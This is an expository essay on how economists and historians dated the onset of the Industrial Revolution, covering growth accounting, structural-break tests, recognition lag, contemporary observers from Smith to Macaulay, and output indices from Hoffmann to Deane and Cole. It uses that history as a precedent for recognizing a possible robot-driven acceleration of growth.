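# Dating the start of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for recognizing robot-driven growth

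## What a growth regime is and what it means to date its start

The Industrial Revolution was the passage, first in Britain, from an economy of farms and hand crafts to one of machines, factories and coal. Textbooks usually place it between about 1760 and 1830. It is probably the most closely studied acceleration of growth in history, but economic historians still disagree about when it started. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, date the start of productivity growth in England to around 1600. Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, is not surprised that the effects on the whole economy did not show until 1830 or 1840. Poor records explain some of that gap, and much of the rest arises because people date different things and call all of them the start.

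A growth regime is a long period in which output grows around one typical rate, set by the same underlying limits. In England before 1600 the main limit was land. Bouscasse and colleagues show that when plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, real wages (wages corrected for prices) rose because fewer people shared the same fields. When the population recovered, wages fell back. By 1630 wages and population were almost exactly what they had been in 1300, and the underlying limits had not changed.

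The onset of a new regime is the date someone assigns to its start, and that date depends on a criterion, whether stated or not. The new pace of growth also has to last. Mokyr credits the historian E. L. Jones with the point that spells of growth before 1750 gave way to retrenchment and stagnation, so a good decade or two is weak evidence of a new regime. Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviewed the recent research on Britain and found "a gradual acceleration rather than a 'take-off'", which leaves no obvious start date.

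### The measures

Output is the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Statisticians can't add loaves to coats directly, so they add up money values and then remove the effect of price changes. If bakers sell 100 loaves at £1 in one year and 104 loaves at £1.05 in the next, their revenue rises by about 9% but their output rises by 4%. GDP (gross domestic product) is the total for the whole economy, and GDP per head is that total, corrected for prices, divided by the population. If output grows by 20% while the population grows by 10%, GDP per head rises by about 9%.

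Nobody measured Britain's GDP in 1780, so historians have to estimate it from the records of individual industries. They combine these records into an output index, which gives each industry a weight. The weight is usually the industry's share of value added (the value of what it sells minus the materials and services it buys) in a chosen year. Suppose cotton output doubles while leather output rises by 10%. If cotton has a weight of 10% and leather 90%, the index rises by 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19%. If cotton's weight is 30% and leather's is 70%, it rises by 37%. The choice of weight nearly doubles the measured growth, even though the production records are the same.

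To find out where growth came from, economists use growth accounting, which splits it into the part that extra inputs explain and a remainder. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, gives the standard formula, which one can arrange as

ΔY/Y = s_K × ΔK/K + s_L × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads), L is labour, and s_K and s_L are the shares of national income that go to capital and to workers. A mostly agricultural economy also needs a term for land. Using income shares as weights assumes that markets are competitive, so that each input earns what it adds to output. The last term is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs combined. Suppose output grows by 2% a year, capital by 2% and labour by 1%, and capital takes 40% of income. The inputs explain 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 percentage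 points of growth, and TFP growth is the remaining 0.6. Output per worker grows by 1%, of which extra capital per worker supplies 0.4 points and TFP 0.6.

TFP is what remains after the subtraction, so nobody observes it directly. The OECD warns that this remainder also includes measurement errors and the effects of the business cycle. Estimates also depend heavily on the model. In the simplest model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, with land and labour as the only inputs, English productivity grows by 19% a decade after 1810. When they add capital and let the importance of land fall as coal and steam take over the supply of energy, the figure drops to 5%.

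The remaining tool is the structural break, a date when the trend of a series changes by more than its usual fluctuations can explain. Suppose growth averages 1% a year but typically strays two points from that because harvests fail and trade slumps. A single year of 3% growth is then within the normal range. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so over 16 years it is 2/√16, or half a point. If the trend has risen from 1% to 2%, the rise is twice that error, which is the usual rough standard for taking a change seriously. A rise of only half a point would take 64 years to meet the same standard.

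Real cases are harder, because the analyst does not know in advance which date to test. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for a break of unknown timing among the major innovations of the previous fifteen years. The usual procedure tests every candidate date and holds the strongest result to a stricter standard, because a search over many dates is more likely to find an apparent break by chance. The procedure becomes unreliable near the ends of the data, so most researchers do not look for breaks in the first and last 15% of their observations, as van Norden (2010) explains in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*. With a century of annual figures, the test therefore cannot date a break to the latest 15 years, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether growth has just changed.

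### Four criteria for an onset

One way to date the start of a growth regime is by its first key inventions. In 1769, James Watt patented the separate condenser, which let steam engines use far less fuel, and Richard Arkwright patented his water frame for spinning. Because patents are dated, an observer can apply this criterion early and without statistics. But a machine can be famous long before it has much effect on the whole economy, and Crafts's growth accounting shows only modest total factor productivity growth in the decades after the key inventions.

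A different sign is a change in the kinds of work people do. This can happen well before machines are introduced, as when a family gives up farming to weave cloth at home for a merchant. Leigh Shaw-Taylor's team found that farming's share of male workers in Britain fell from 64% to 42% between 1600 and 1740, according to the University of Cambridge's *'Nation of makers'* (2024). One objection to this criterion is that people may change occupations without the economy growing any faster.

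A rise in the growth rate of output meets that objection, but it comes late, for an arithmetic reason that Mokyr sets out. Total growth is the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of output. Suppose a modern sector produces 10% of output and grows by 4% a year, while a traditional sector produces the rest and grows by 1%. Total growth is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3%. The modern sector reaches 21% of the economy after thirty years and about a third after fifty. The two sectors are equal in size only after about 75 years, when total growth reaches 2.5%. At the outset, the modern sector's faster growth adds only 0.3 percentage points to total growth, which ordinary bad harvests could easily hide.

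Growth in productivity or income per head comes closest to measuring what most people want to know, which is whether they or their grandchildren will be better off. It is also the criterion most affected by other forces. Rapid population growth can hold down income per head even as factories multiply, and TFP is uncertain because it is calculated as a remainder.

An invented country shows how far apart the four can fall. Its output grows by 1% a year and its population by 0.5%, so income per head grows by about 0.5%. Two thirds of its workers farm. In year 20, villagers begin weaving and making nails at home, and farming's share of employment begins a long decline. They produce about as much in this work as they did farming, so total growth does not change. In year 100, inventors patent a spinning machine and a better furnace. Cotton and iron, which make up a tenth of output, now grow by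 4% a year, as in Mokyr's example, while everything else still grows by 1%. At the same time, population growth rises to 1.2%.

Four historians with perfect records try to date the onset. The historian of employment picks year 20, and the historian of technology picks year 100. The other two, who study output and income per head, look for growth 50% above the old rate. Output growth passes that mark, 1.5%, around year 120. Growth in income per head doesn't reach its mark, 0.75%, until around year 149, and for more than thirty years after the inventions it is slower than it was before them. The answers span about 130 years, though none of the historians has made a mistake. Even if they agreed on a criterion, such as output growth, the date would depend on the threshold. If the historian of output had looked for a doubling of growth, year 120 would have become year 151.

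Mokyr concludes that there is no test to apply. National income grew gradually in Britain while patents and cotton output grew much faster, and the figures give no way to decide which of them "measures" the Industrial Revolution. He treats the term as historians' convenient name for a series of events. That seems right about the name, but once someone has fixed a criterion and a threshold, the date is a factual claim and can be wrong. If cotton and iron in the invented country had really made up 5% of output and not 10%, year 120 would be wrong by the historian's own criterion.

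### Recognition lag

The question matters in practice because some forecasters expect robots that build more robots and factories to speed up growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. People have begun to think about what governments should do if that happens. They might propose policies that start "when growth takes off", such as a fund that pays citizens a share of the extra income or a tax that applies above a certain growth rate. Any such policy needs someone to determine that growth has taken off, and the invented country's historians could not have agreed on that even with perfect records and unlimited time.

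*Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a page from Lumen Learning's open economics textbook, defines the recognition lag as the time between when a macroeconomic problem arises and when policy makers become aware of it. The definition is meant for recessions, where the lag lasts months. For a growth regime, the recognition lag is the time between the dated onset and when informed observers broadly agree that it happened. The lag can grow because observers notice the onset late or because they disagree about it, and these two causes need different remedies.

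Lateness is the time the evidence takes to arrive. Statisticians can measure a quarter only once it is over, and then they revise what they published. Each version of a figure is called a data vintage, and vintages can contradict each other: the first estimates of US output for the third quarter of 1990 showed growth, and revised figures showed only months later that a recession had begun. For a change in long-run growth, noise is a larger obstacle. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that American economists published at the time. Economists now mostly agree that growth in US labour productivity (output per hour worked) picked up in the middle of the 1990s, but the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put the long-run rate at 1.2% in early 1995 and 1.3% in early 1999, then raised it to 2.0% in 2000. Economists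 were no quicker to recognize an earlier slowdown. The Council lowered its estimate in steps from 2.8% in 1970 to 1.5% by 1979, and economists needed about five years to grasp the slowdown's full size.

Forecasters were slow to notice because the data were noisy, not because they were careless. Edge and colleagues point out that the usual year-to-year swing in productivity growth was about as large as the shifts themselves. By the square-root rule, a shift of that size needs about four years of data to stand out. They also found that the forecasts closely match a simple rule in which the estimated trend moves each year about 11.5% of the way toward the latest growth figure. If the trend rises permanently, an estimate that follows this rule covers half the rise in about six years and nine tenths of it in about nineteen. These figures are for shifts of about a percentage point. A change many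 times larger than the usual yearly swing would stand out much sooner.

Even after the evidence is in, people can disagree about how to read it. By the early 2000s most American economists accepted that productivity growth had picked up, yet the studies that van Norden surveys place the break in 1994, 1995, 1997 or 1998. The economist Ray Fair argued in 2004 that late 1995 was only a low point in the business cycle, and that productivity growth, corrected for the cycle, hardly improved over the next four years. More data and faster statistics can reduce lateness, but they can't settle disagreement over criteria, as the invented country shows. People can reduce that disagreement only by choosing the series and the threshold beforehand.

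Even that may not give a steady answer. James Kahn and Robert Rich built a statistical model that estimates, quarter by quarter, whether the US economy is in a state of high or low productivity growth, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the updates. Van Norden tracked the estimates for the first quarter of 2006. In September 2006 the model put the probability that the economy had been in the low-growth state that quarter at well under 10%. By December 2008 that probability was well over 95%, and fifteen months later it was under 60%.

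## 1760 to 1948: what people saw at the time, and how the event got a name and a date

The American economists who took about five years to grasp a productivity slowdown had official figures, but Adam Smith had almost none. When the Scottish philosopher published *The Wealth of Nations*, the founding work of modern economics, in 1776, Britain had no census and no count of what its workshops made. He still understood why people overlook growth. In a passage reprinted in AdamSmithWorks' *Book II, Chapter 3*, he wrote that a country's progress is often too gradual for anyone to feel over a few years. Meanwhile, one trade or district may be shrinking, which leads people who see it to suspect that the whole country is in decay.

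Smith's remedy was to compare dates far apart. He was certain that England's output was much greater than at the restoration of Charles II in 1660, a little more than a century earlier. Yet hardly five years had passed in that time without a book or pamphlet claiming to prove that the nation's wealth was falling and its trade was ruined. Smith added that many of the writers were intelligent and believed what they wrote. His advice is sound for detecting a slow change in noisy figures, but anyone who follows it will learn of a new growth regime a lifetime or more after it began.

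### Why the economists expected growth to end

Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the three leading economists of the period, all thought that growth would eventually stop. They expected the economy to end in a stationary state, in which output and population stop rising and wages and profits stay low.

In *Of the Profits of Stock*, a chapter from the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* (AdamSmithWorks), Smith begins by arguing that when many rich merchants invest in the same trade, their competition lowers its profits, and that when investment grows in every trade, profits fall everywhere. Nobody could measure the average profit of a whole country, so he used interest rates as a gauge. The Dutch government borrowed at 2% and sound private borrowers at 3%. In England the government paid 3% and private borrowers between 3.5% and 4.5%. Smith concluded that Holland was running out of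 good investments and was close to its "full complement of riches", and that England was heading the same way but had further to go.

Malthus, a clergyman, argued in 1798 that population keeps doubling if nothing checks it (1, 2, 4, 8), while the food supply can at best grow by equal steps (1, 2, 3, 4). Ricardo, a London stockbroker, explained in 1817 how the shortage of land would affect the economy. Suppose ten workers grow 100 sacks of grain on a village's best field. The population grows, and ten more workers take up a poorer field that yields 80 sacks. Another ten get 60 sacks from a field that is poorer still. Total output has risen from 100 sacks to 240, but output per worker has fallen from 10 sacks to 8. A better plough would raise all three yields and delay the problem, but the village can't make more land.

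All three were wrong about Britain, but the historian E. A. Wrigley (2003) argues in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that their view was reasonable on the evidence they had. Almost everything people made came from the land. Wool needed pasture, iron needed woodland for charcoal, and carts needed horses, which ate fodder. Industries competed with each other and with food production for the same land, so each step of growth made the next one harder. Wrigley calls this an organic economy and traces its limit to energy. Plants capture less than half a percent of the sunlight that reaches them. He estimates that all the plants in the United Kingdom could have supplied at most the equivalent of 40 million tons of coal a year, and people could use only part of that.

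Recent history seemed to support the theory, though Smith's best precedent was a single country, the Netherlands. About 40% of Dutch workers were in farming in the 1670s, a share England reached only around 1800. Towns of 5,000 people or more held 24.7% of the Dutch population in 1600 and 27.5% of the English in 1800. But Dutch growth slowed towards the end of the seventeenth century, and the share of Dutch people in towns fell from about 34% in 1700 to 29.5% in 1800. England was a century or more behind the most advanced economy in Europe, and that economy had stopped growing.

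Coal is the problem for this argument. In the early decades of the nineteenth century, British mines already produced more than 20 million tons a year, about half of Wrigley's theoretical maximum for all the country's plants. His estimates in VoxEU imply that coal supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, 50% in the first decade of the eighteenth century and 79% a century later. When Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the laws of nature had permanently limited what land could yield, most of the country's energy no longer came from what grew on the land each year.

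Wrigley answers that coal at first replaced only firewood. It could boil salt pans and heat houses, but ploughing, hauling and hammering still took muscle, which needed food. Only the steam engine turned coal into motion, and for decades engines wasted nearly all of the heat. This is a good defence of Smith in 1776, when hardly any engines drove machinery. It is weaker for Ricardo, and weaker still for John Stuart Mill, the dominant British economist of the mid-nineteenth century. In 1848 Mill still argued that manufacturing takes all its materials from the land, so diminishing returns must eventually affect factories too, though he also found reasons for hope.

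Mokyr judges the economists of the time more harshly than Wrigley does. He thinks most of them rejected the possibility of lasting growth largely on theoretical grounds, regardless of events. But he accepts that nobody in 1815 could have known whether the progress of manufactures was temporary. Historians of economics also disagree about how literally to take the stationary state, since the economists who wrote about it put it so far off that it may have been more a device for reasoning than a forecast.

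### Whether Smith noticed

Economic historians used to pay little attention to what Smith and Malthus believed. *The Wealth of Nations* seemed a weak source compared with the figures that modern researchers were assembling, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of Wrigley's essays. Wrigley took the two men seriously again as witnesses, which revived an old question about what Smith had seen.

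Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, finds no sign that Adam Smith knew a new kind of economy was forming, and believes that Smith's contemporaries did not know either. Yet Smith was a professor at Glasgow University for most of the time that James Watt worked in its instrument workshop, from 1756 to 1765.

Smith did notice both machines and falling prices. In a draft from the 1760s, quoted in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the greater productivity*, he remarked that two men with a plough and three horses could cultivate more ground than twenty men with spades. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (2016) highlights his claim that the real price of watches may have fallen by as much as 95% in a century. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda tested this claim against the reported values of more than 3,200 stolen watches in criminal trials at London's Old Bailey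 between 1685 and 1810. According to Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, they found that real prices in nearly every category fell by about 1.3% a year. That is roughly 73% in a century, whereas a 95% fall would require almost 3% a year. Smith was right that prices were falling but, unless he meant only an extreme case, he overstated how fast.

Cheaper watches were not enough to show an industrial revolution, and in 1776 there was little else to see. Arkwright's water frame was seven years old. According to the Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee's *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England*, Watt's engine reached the cotton industry only in 1785, when he and his partner Matthew Boulton built one for a mill in Nottinghamshire. Adam Smith probably saw technical progress clearly in the trades where it was happening, and had no reason to think its pace was about to change.

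### Who did notice

Wrigley goes further than Kennedy. He writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that an ordinary person in the 1790s would have been astonished to learn that future generations would say he was living through a revolution. Several other scholars point out that economists and novelists were silent about it before 1830. Mokyr calls the claim that contemporaries were unaware "simply and patently false". He thinks its defenders have relied on the wrong writers. Malthus cared mainly about population and farming, and Jane Austen lived mostly in the south of England, while the new factories stood in a few districts of the Midlands and the north.

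In 1814 Patrick Colquhoun, a Scottish merchant and statistician, wrote that nobody could contemplate the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years "without wonder and astonishment", and he singled out steam engines and textile machinery. A year later Robert Owen, who ran cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, credited mechanical inventions with a rapid increase in the country's wealth, industry and population. Colquhoun wrote before any historian had proposed a date, and his round figure of thirty years puts the start of the rapid progress at about 1784.

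Colquhoun also estimated the income of Great Britain and Ireland at about £430 million a year, and divided it among the social classes. Gregory King, a herald and early statistician, had earlier put the income of England and Wales in 1688 at £43.5 million, and Joseph Massie made a list of numbers and earnings in the middle of the eighteenth century to show who would bear a tax on sugar. William Pitt's income tax prompted several more estimates around 1800. *The First Industrial Revolution* (Deane, 1965) adjusts these figures to modern definitions and gets an average income in England and Wales of £8 to £9 a head at the end of the seventeenth century, £12 to £13 in the 1750s and about £22 at the end of the eighteenth century.

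On those figures, money income per head rose by about three quarters in the last half-century. But prices were rising too, and without a reliable measure of them nobody could say how much of the rise was real. Comparing King's estimate with Colquhoun's would have been even less reliable. Colquhoun's total was ten times King's, but he included Scotland and Ireland, and he wrote at the end of a long war that had pushed prices up. Each estimate covered a single year and was made for its own purpose, usually taxation, and none of these men could calculate a growth rate.

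No one knew how many people there were, either. Opponents defeated a proposal for a census in 1753 as "subversive of the last remains of English liberty", and the first official count came in 1801. Until then, as Toynbee recounts, writers made wild guesses. Richard Price, a minister who wrote on public finance, calculated that the population had shrunk from 6.6 million in 1690 to 4.8 million in 1777. John Howlett, an Essex vicar, put it at 8.7 million in 1780. The growth rates that Toynbee preferred, which rest on parish registers of baptisms and burials, imply about 7.2 million by 1781. A respected author could therefore convince readers that the population was collapsing while it was growing at 6% a decade. For the same national income, Price's total would have given an income per person 82% higher than Howlett's.

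Employment figures were no better. King counted 240,000 artisans and their families in the 1690s, and Arthur Young, a writer on farming, counted 3 million people in manufacturing in 1769. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the manufacturing population grew more than twelvefold in about 75 years, well before the factories. Toynbee rightly judged them too vague and inconsistent to rely on. Someone at the time who trusted the available numbers could have concluded that an industrial revolution was under way in 1770, or that the nation was in decline in 1777.

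Foreign visitors could see the change more easily than Lancashire residents because they compared Manchester with home, not with the year before. Johann Georg May, a Prussian official who toured British industry in 1814, reported hundreds of Manchester factories five or six storeys high. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French political writer, came in 1835 and noted both the wealth that flowed out of the city and the filth in which its workers lived. Such differences between countries can reveal a new kind of economy quickly, but they can't show when the change began. Novelists took up the subject at about the same time, and Mokyr lists factory scenes in books by Dickens, Disraeli and several lesser-known writers of the 1840s.

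Thomas Babington Macaulay made the boldest forecast in an 1830 review, reprinted by Econlib, of a gloomy book by the poet Robert Southey. He imagined that in 1930 fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed, would live in Great Britain and Ireland. Every house would contain machines built on principles not yet discovered, and all travel would be by steam. He admitted that many readers would think this prophecy insane. The actual population around 1930 was about 49 million. He was wrong about steam, since people were travelling by car by then, and he was wrong to expect that the national debt would look trifling.

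Macaulay had no national accounts either. He pointed to cheaper manufactured goods and to death records, from which he inferred that people were living longer. He also listed the public debts that earlier generations had wrongly expected to ruin the country. He knew that 1830 was a year of great distress but considered it a temporary setback: "A single breaker may recede; but the tide is evidently coming in." In his view, conditions had improved steadily for centuries and were likely to keep improving, yet "nobody seems to reckon on any improvement during the next generation." He did not mention any recent change in the rate of growth. He forecast the results of the new regime better than any economist of his day by assuming that the old trend would continue.

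Better figures arrived within a few years. George Porter, who ran the Board of Trade's statistical department, set up in the 1830s, published *The Progress of the Nation* from 1836. He collected series on population, production, trade and consumption since the start of the century. By then a reader could see the growth of cotton and iron in official numbers. Porter did not combine his series into a weighted output index, so the book gave no growth rate for the whole economy. Because the series began in 1800, they could not show whether growth had changed before then.

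### A name from abroad

People in Britain were slow to call any of this a revolution. Mokyr reports that scholars long credited the phrase "industrial revolution" to two French-speaking writers, the French economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui in 1837 and the Belgian Natalis Briavoinne in 1839. A French diplomat, Louis-Guillaume Otto, had already used it in a letter of 1799.

Blanqui compared events in England to the French Revolution and attributed them to Watt and Arkwright. His focus on invention implies a start in 1769, when both men took out their patents. Friedrich Engels, a German manufacturer's son who worked for his family's firm in Manchester, published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845. He dated the industrial revolution to the second half of the eighteenth century, when the steam engine and cotton machinery came in, but he cared most about the new class of wage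 workers that the machines had created. The book was written in German and not translated into English until the 1880s.

The name came from foreigners, which fits what their travellers had noticed. The French in particular had just lived through a political revolution and were used to dividing history into before and after. The word "revolution" also implied that the change was fast, which later historians worked hard to dispute.

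Meanwhile educated opinion in Britain had changed. Wrigley writes in VoxEU that Karl Marx's generation was the first to fully appreciate the new age. They saw that output was rising fast and expected the rise to continue, though they disagreed about who would benefit. By the Great Exhibition of 1851, Wrigley adds, all well-informed observers agreed that Britain had the most productive economy in the world. Few people had yet asked when its rapid growth had started.

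### How 1760 became the start

Toynbee gave the lectures that fixed the date at Oxford in 1880 and 1881. He died in 1883, aged thirty, and his students published the lectures the next year from his notes and theirs. He was more interested in poverty than in growth, and he told his audience to study the past with the problems of their own time in mind. He defined the industrial revolution by the change he considered essential, in which competition replaced the medieval regulations that had governed how people produced and shared wealth.

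This criterion does not lead to 1760. Smith's attack on regulation appeared in 1776, and Parliament removed the old rules gradually, well into the nineteenth century. In his lectures, Toynbee described the England of 1760 as a "before" picture to contrast with the England of his own time. He said that until 1760 the old industrial system prevailed and none of the great mechanical inventions had been introduced. Elsewhere in the lectures he placed *The Wealth of Nations* "on the eve" of the revolution, which implies a start after 1776, and he dated the introduction of the factory system to 1785.

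Toynbee's own figures do not point to one year either. He estimated that the population of England and Wales grew by about 18% between 1700 and 1750 and 52% between 1750 and 1801, and his decade-by-decade figures put the start of the faster growth in 1751. Enclosure, the conversion of common fields and wasteland into private farms, did speed up around 1760, from a few hundred thousand acres in the fifty years before to nearly seven million in the eighty-odd years after. But Lancashire's population had already grown by nearly 80% between 1700 and 1750, and ironmasters had begun to smelt with coal in the 1740s, by his own account. He had good evidence that much changed in the later eighteenth century, but he seems to have chosen 1760 within that period because it was convenient for his lectures.

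Even so, according to Deane, nobody seriously challenged the starting point for about half a century, and the disputes were about causes. Howe's *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes how historical economists between 1890 and 1914 credited tariffs and state protection for Britain's early industry, while most of the economics profession held to Toynbee's implicit view that industry took off once the old restrictions had gone.

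Mokyr classes the French historian Paul Mantoux, whose book on the eighteenth century appeared in English in 1928, with the historians who saw the factory and the large firm as central to the Industrial Revolution. Mantoux also used statistics on overseas trade, the one part of the economy with a long and nearly complete series, because customs officials had recorded it throughout the eighteenth century. Imports, exports and the tonnage of ships leaving port rose almost vertically after a slump in 1781. The trade figures thus pointed to the 1780s, as Colquhoun's thirty years had. But foreign trade was only part of the economy, and the American war had depressed it just before the rise.

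John Clapham, a Cambridge economic historian, objected to the term Industrial Revolution more than to the date, and avoided the term altogether. In *An Economic History of Modern Britain*, which began to appear in 1926, he examined how much of the economy had changed, trade by trade and region by region. He found that no British industry had been through a complete technical revolution by 1830, and that farm work and domestic service were still the two largest occupations in 1851. He judged by how far the new methods had spread, and by that standard any start in the eighteenth century is far too early. Toynbee's figures give some support, since 28% of the population still depended on farming in 1831, though that share had fallen quickly, from 35% in 1811.

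John Nef, an American historian, pushed the start back by more than two centuries. In a 1934 article on technology and large-scale industry between 1540 and 1640, he argued that the rise of industry was one long process lasting from the middle of the sixteenth century to the end of the nineteenth. He judged by the scale of enterprise and the technical changes that made large works possible, and coal was central to his argument. Wrigley's later estimates in VoxEU confirm that coal use was already growing. It rose more than fivefold in England and Wales between the 1560s and the 1650s, but was still only about 2% of its level in the 1850s.

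The same estimates make it hard to date the start of the Industrial Revolution from coal. Coal consumption per head doubled roughly every fifty years for three centuries, at a remarkably uniform rate, with no change in trend at 1760 or any other date. Nef was right that growth in coal began early, but for that reason his evidence supports a continuous process better than a first revolution with its own dates.

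T. S. Ashton's short book *The Industrial Revolution, 1760-1830*, published in 1948, settled the date for textbooks. It kept Toynbee's starting year but justified it differently, by comparing the periods before and after. Ashton wrote that between 1700 and 1760 Britain experienced no revolution in its techniques of production, the structure of its industry or the life of its people. After 1760 inventions followed one another quickly, and by 1830 the first railway between two large cities was open. He knew that the word "revolution" misled people about the speed of change, but thought it was so familiar that replacing it would be pedantic.

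Seven years later Ashton gave another date. In a book on the eighteenth century that Deane quotes, he wrote that almost every available series of industrial output turned sharply upward after 1782. The last eighteen years of the century accounted for more than half of its growth in coal shipments and nine tenths of its growth in cotton exports. The two dates are compatible because he based the first on inventions and the second on output. But the leading authority on the period had given two starts about twenty years apart, and readers mostly remembered the first, which had less quantitative evidence behind it.

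### How long recognition took

The table counts the years from 1760 to each milestone, and also from 1782, the year after which Ashton's output series turn upward.

| Year | What happened | Years after 1760 | Years after 1782 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Smith expects growth to end in a stationary state | 16 | none |
| 1798 | Malthus argues that population will outrun food | 38 | 16 |
| 1814 | Colquhoun marvels at thirty years of progress in manufactures | 54 | 32 |
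| 1817 | Ricardo calls the limits of land permanent | 57 | 35 |
| 1830 | Macaulay predicts a century of growing wealth | 70 | 48 |
| 1836 | Porter begins to publish long statistical series | 76 | 54 |
| 1837 | Blanqui writes of an industrial revolution | 77 | 55 |
| 1845 | Engels ties it to the making of a working class | 85 | 63 |
| 1851 | Observers at the Great Exhibition agree on Britain's lead | 91 | 69 |
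| 1884 | Toynbee's lectures spread the name and the date | 124 | 102 |
| 1926 | Clapham stresses how slowly and unevenly methods changed | 166 | 144 |
| 1934 | Nef moves the start to the sixteenth century | 174 | 152 |
| 1948 | Ashton fixes 1760 to 1830 in the textbooks | 188 | 166 |

The recognition lag ends when informed observers broadly agree that a new regime has begun, and the table has several candidates for that date. Colquhoun expressed his admiration 54 years after 1760, but Ricardo, who was at least as well informed, published the opposite expectation three years later. The middle of the nineteenth century is a better choice because most informed people, though not Mill, had by then accepted that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising. That gives a lag of about 90 years from 1760, or 70 from 1782. If observers must also agree on a rough start date, the lag is at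 least 124 years, and Nef reopened the question fifty years after that.

Some of this delay was unavoidable because the modern sector was small, and harvests and wars swamped its effects, as Mokyr's arithmetic predicts. Some of it came from missing data, above all the census that opponents blocked in 1753. But neither the statistics of the 1830s nor the fifty years of scholarship between Toynbee and Nef settled the date. The historians who proposed one were each measuring something different. The German economist Walther Hoffmann's index of British industrial output since 1700, which gave them a common series to argue over, became available in English only in 1955.

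## 1955 to 1992: the first output series, and how Crafts and Harley cut the growth rates

Hoffmann published a first version of his index in a German journal in 1934 and the full study in 1940, and the English edition of 1955 brought it to a wider public. According to the growth rates Mokyr tabulates from the index, British industrial output grew by 0.67% a year between 1700 and 1760 and by 2.45% a year between 1760 and 1800. The faster growth began around 1770, just after Watt and Arkwright took out their patents, so historians could now use output data to date the start of the Industrial Revolution.

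Economists built on that curve for a quarter of a century. Then Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, working separately, found that much of its sudden acceleration came from how Hoffmann and his successors had compiled their figures. By 1992 most of that acceleration had disappeared from the standard estimates.

### Hoffmann's missing industries

Hoffmann collected yearly output records for as many industries as he could find and combined them using weights that reflected employment. Some of the records were poor guides. For woollen cloth he used the output of Yorkshire, which was taking business from the older cloth districts of Norfolk and the West of England, so its growth overstated that of the whole industry. A review article, *An Index of the Output of British Industry Since 1700* (1956), made this criticism a year after the translation appeared. Its most serious objection concerned the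 industries that had left no yearly records.

The reviewer explained the problem with an economy of two sectors that start out equal in size. One has yearly records and doubles its output every fifteen years, while the other has no records and does not grow. Total output rises from 200 to 500 in thirty years, or 3.1% a year, but an index that follows the recorded sector quadruples, which is 4.7% a year. Hoffmann revised his weights at intervals, but this doesn't solve the problem because he joined the segments of the index so that each began where the previous one ended. Only the recorded sector moves the index within a segment, and the joining cancels the correction that new weights would have made.

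Economists could not detect the error from employment figures either. If the recorded industries raise both output and output per worker by 5% a year, they need no extra workers, so the split of employment between recorded and unrecorded industries stays the same. The index then shows 5% growth even though half the economy is stagnant.

The reviewer called this a serious error but saw no easy way to do better. Anyone with records for only one sector could do little except assume that it represented the rest. Historians kept using the index, and Harley did not work out how much the error mattered until 1982.

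### Rostow's two decades

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the economist Walt Rostow argued that every country that modernizes goes through a "take-off", a period of about two decades in which investment rises from 5% or less of national income to more than 10% and one or more manufacturing industries grow very fast. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

In this theory, the investment rate sets the pace of growth. If an economy needs £3.50 of new capital to produce an extra £1 a year, investing 5% of its income gives growth of 1.4% a year, and investing 10% gives 2.9%. A country that doubles its investment rate in twenty years therefore doubles its growth rate over the same period, and historians can date the change to within a generation. Mokyr's arithmetic for a modern and a traditional sector implies a slower change, because a small modern sector can't speed up the whole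 economy that quickly, however fast it grows. In 1960 nobody could check Rostow's claim against a full set of British accounts.

### Deane and Cole's national accounts

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published such accounts two years later, in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*. They used a different method for each century. For the nineteenth, they multiplied the number of people in each broad occupation, taken from the census, by typical wages, and added income from property, which they estimated from income tax records. They then divided this national income, measured in the money of each census year, by a price index to get real income. The census recorded occupations reasonably well from 1841, but for earlier years they had to project backwards.

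For the eighteenth century, Deane and Cole split the economy into five parts and used a proxy for each. They assumed that agricultural output grew with population, adjusted for trade in grain, and that rents and services also grew with population. These parts made up nearly three quarters of the index, which used weights for about 1700. For industries that sold at home, they used records of excise, a tax on particular goods. For export industries, they used the sum of imports and exports at customs values. The remaining part was government and defence.

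In their index, growth rose in the 1740s and then more sharply in the 1780s and 1790s, with no break in the 1760s or 1770s, the decades traditional accounts had stressed. Wrigley quotes their conclusion that after 1785 output per head grew at more than three times its average rate earlier in the century.

In *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, a later review essay on the book, Harley points out that growth rises in the 1740s because population growth rises, and most of the index follows population. It rises again in the 1780s because foreign trade does. Deane and Cole then used population and trade to explain the accelerations, which Harley thinks is close to circular reasoning. Their date of 1785 was close to the one Mantoux had taken from customs records in the 1920s because both relied on trade figures, so the new national accounts added little independent evidence for that date.

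Other chapters of the book did not fit well with the index. Deane and Cole estimated that textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of all manufacturing more than doubled. For both figures to be right, the rest of manufacturing would have had to grow even faster than the index, although textiles included cotton, the most famous growth industry of the age. Their investment figures did not support Rostow either. They found a gradual rise from 1770 to 1840, and any sharp break came with the railways. Deane and Cole warned that many of the numbers were speculative, but the index quickly became the standard measure of the Industrial Revolution.

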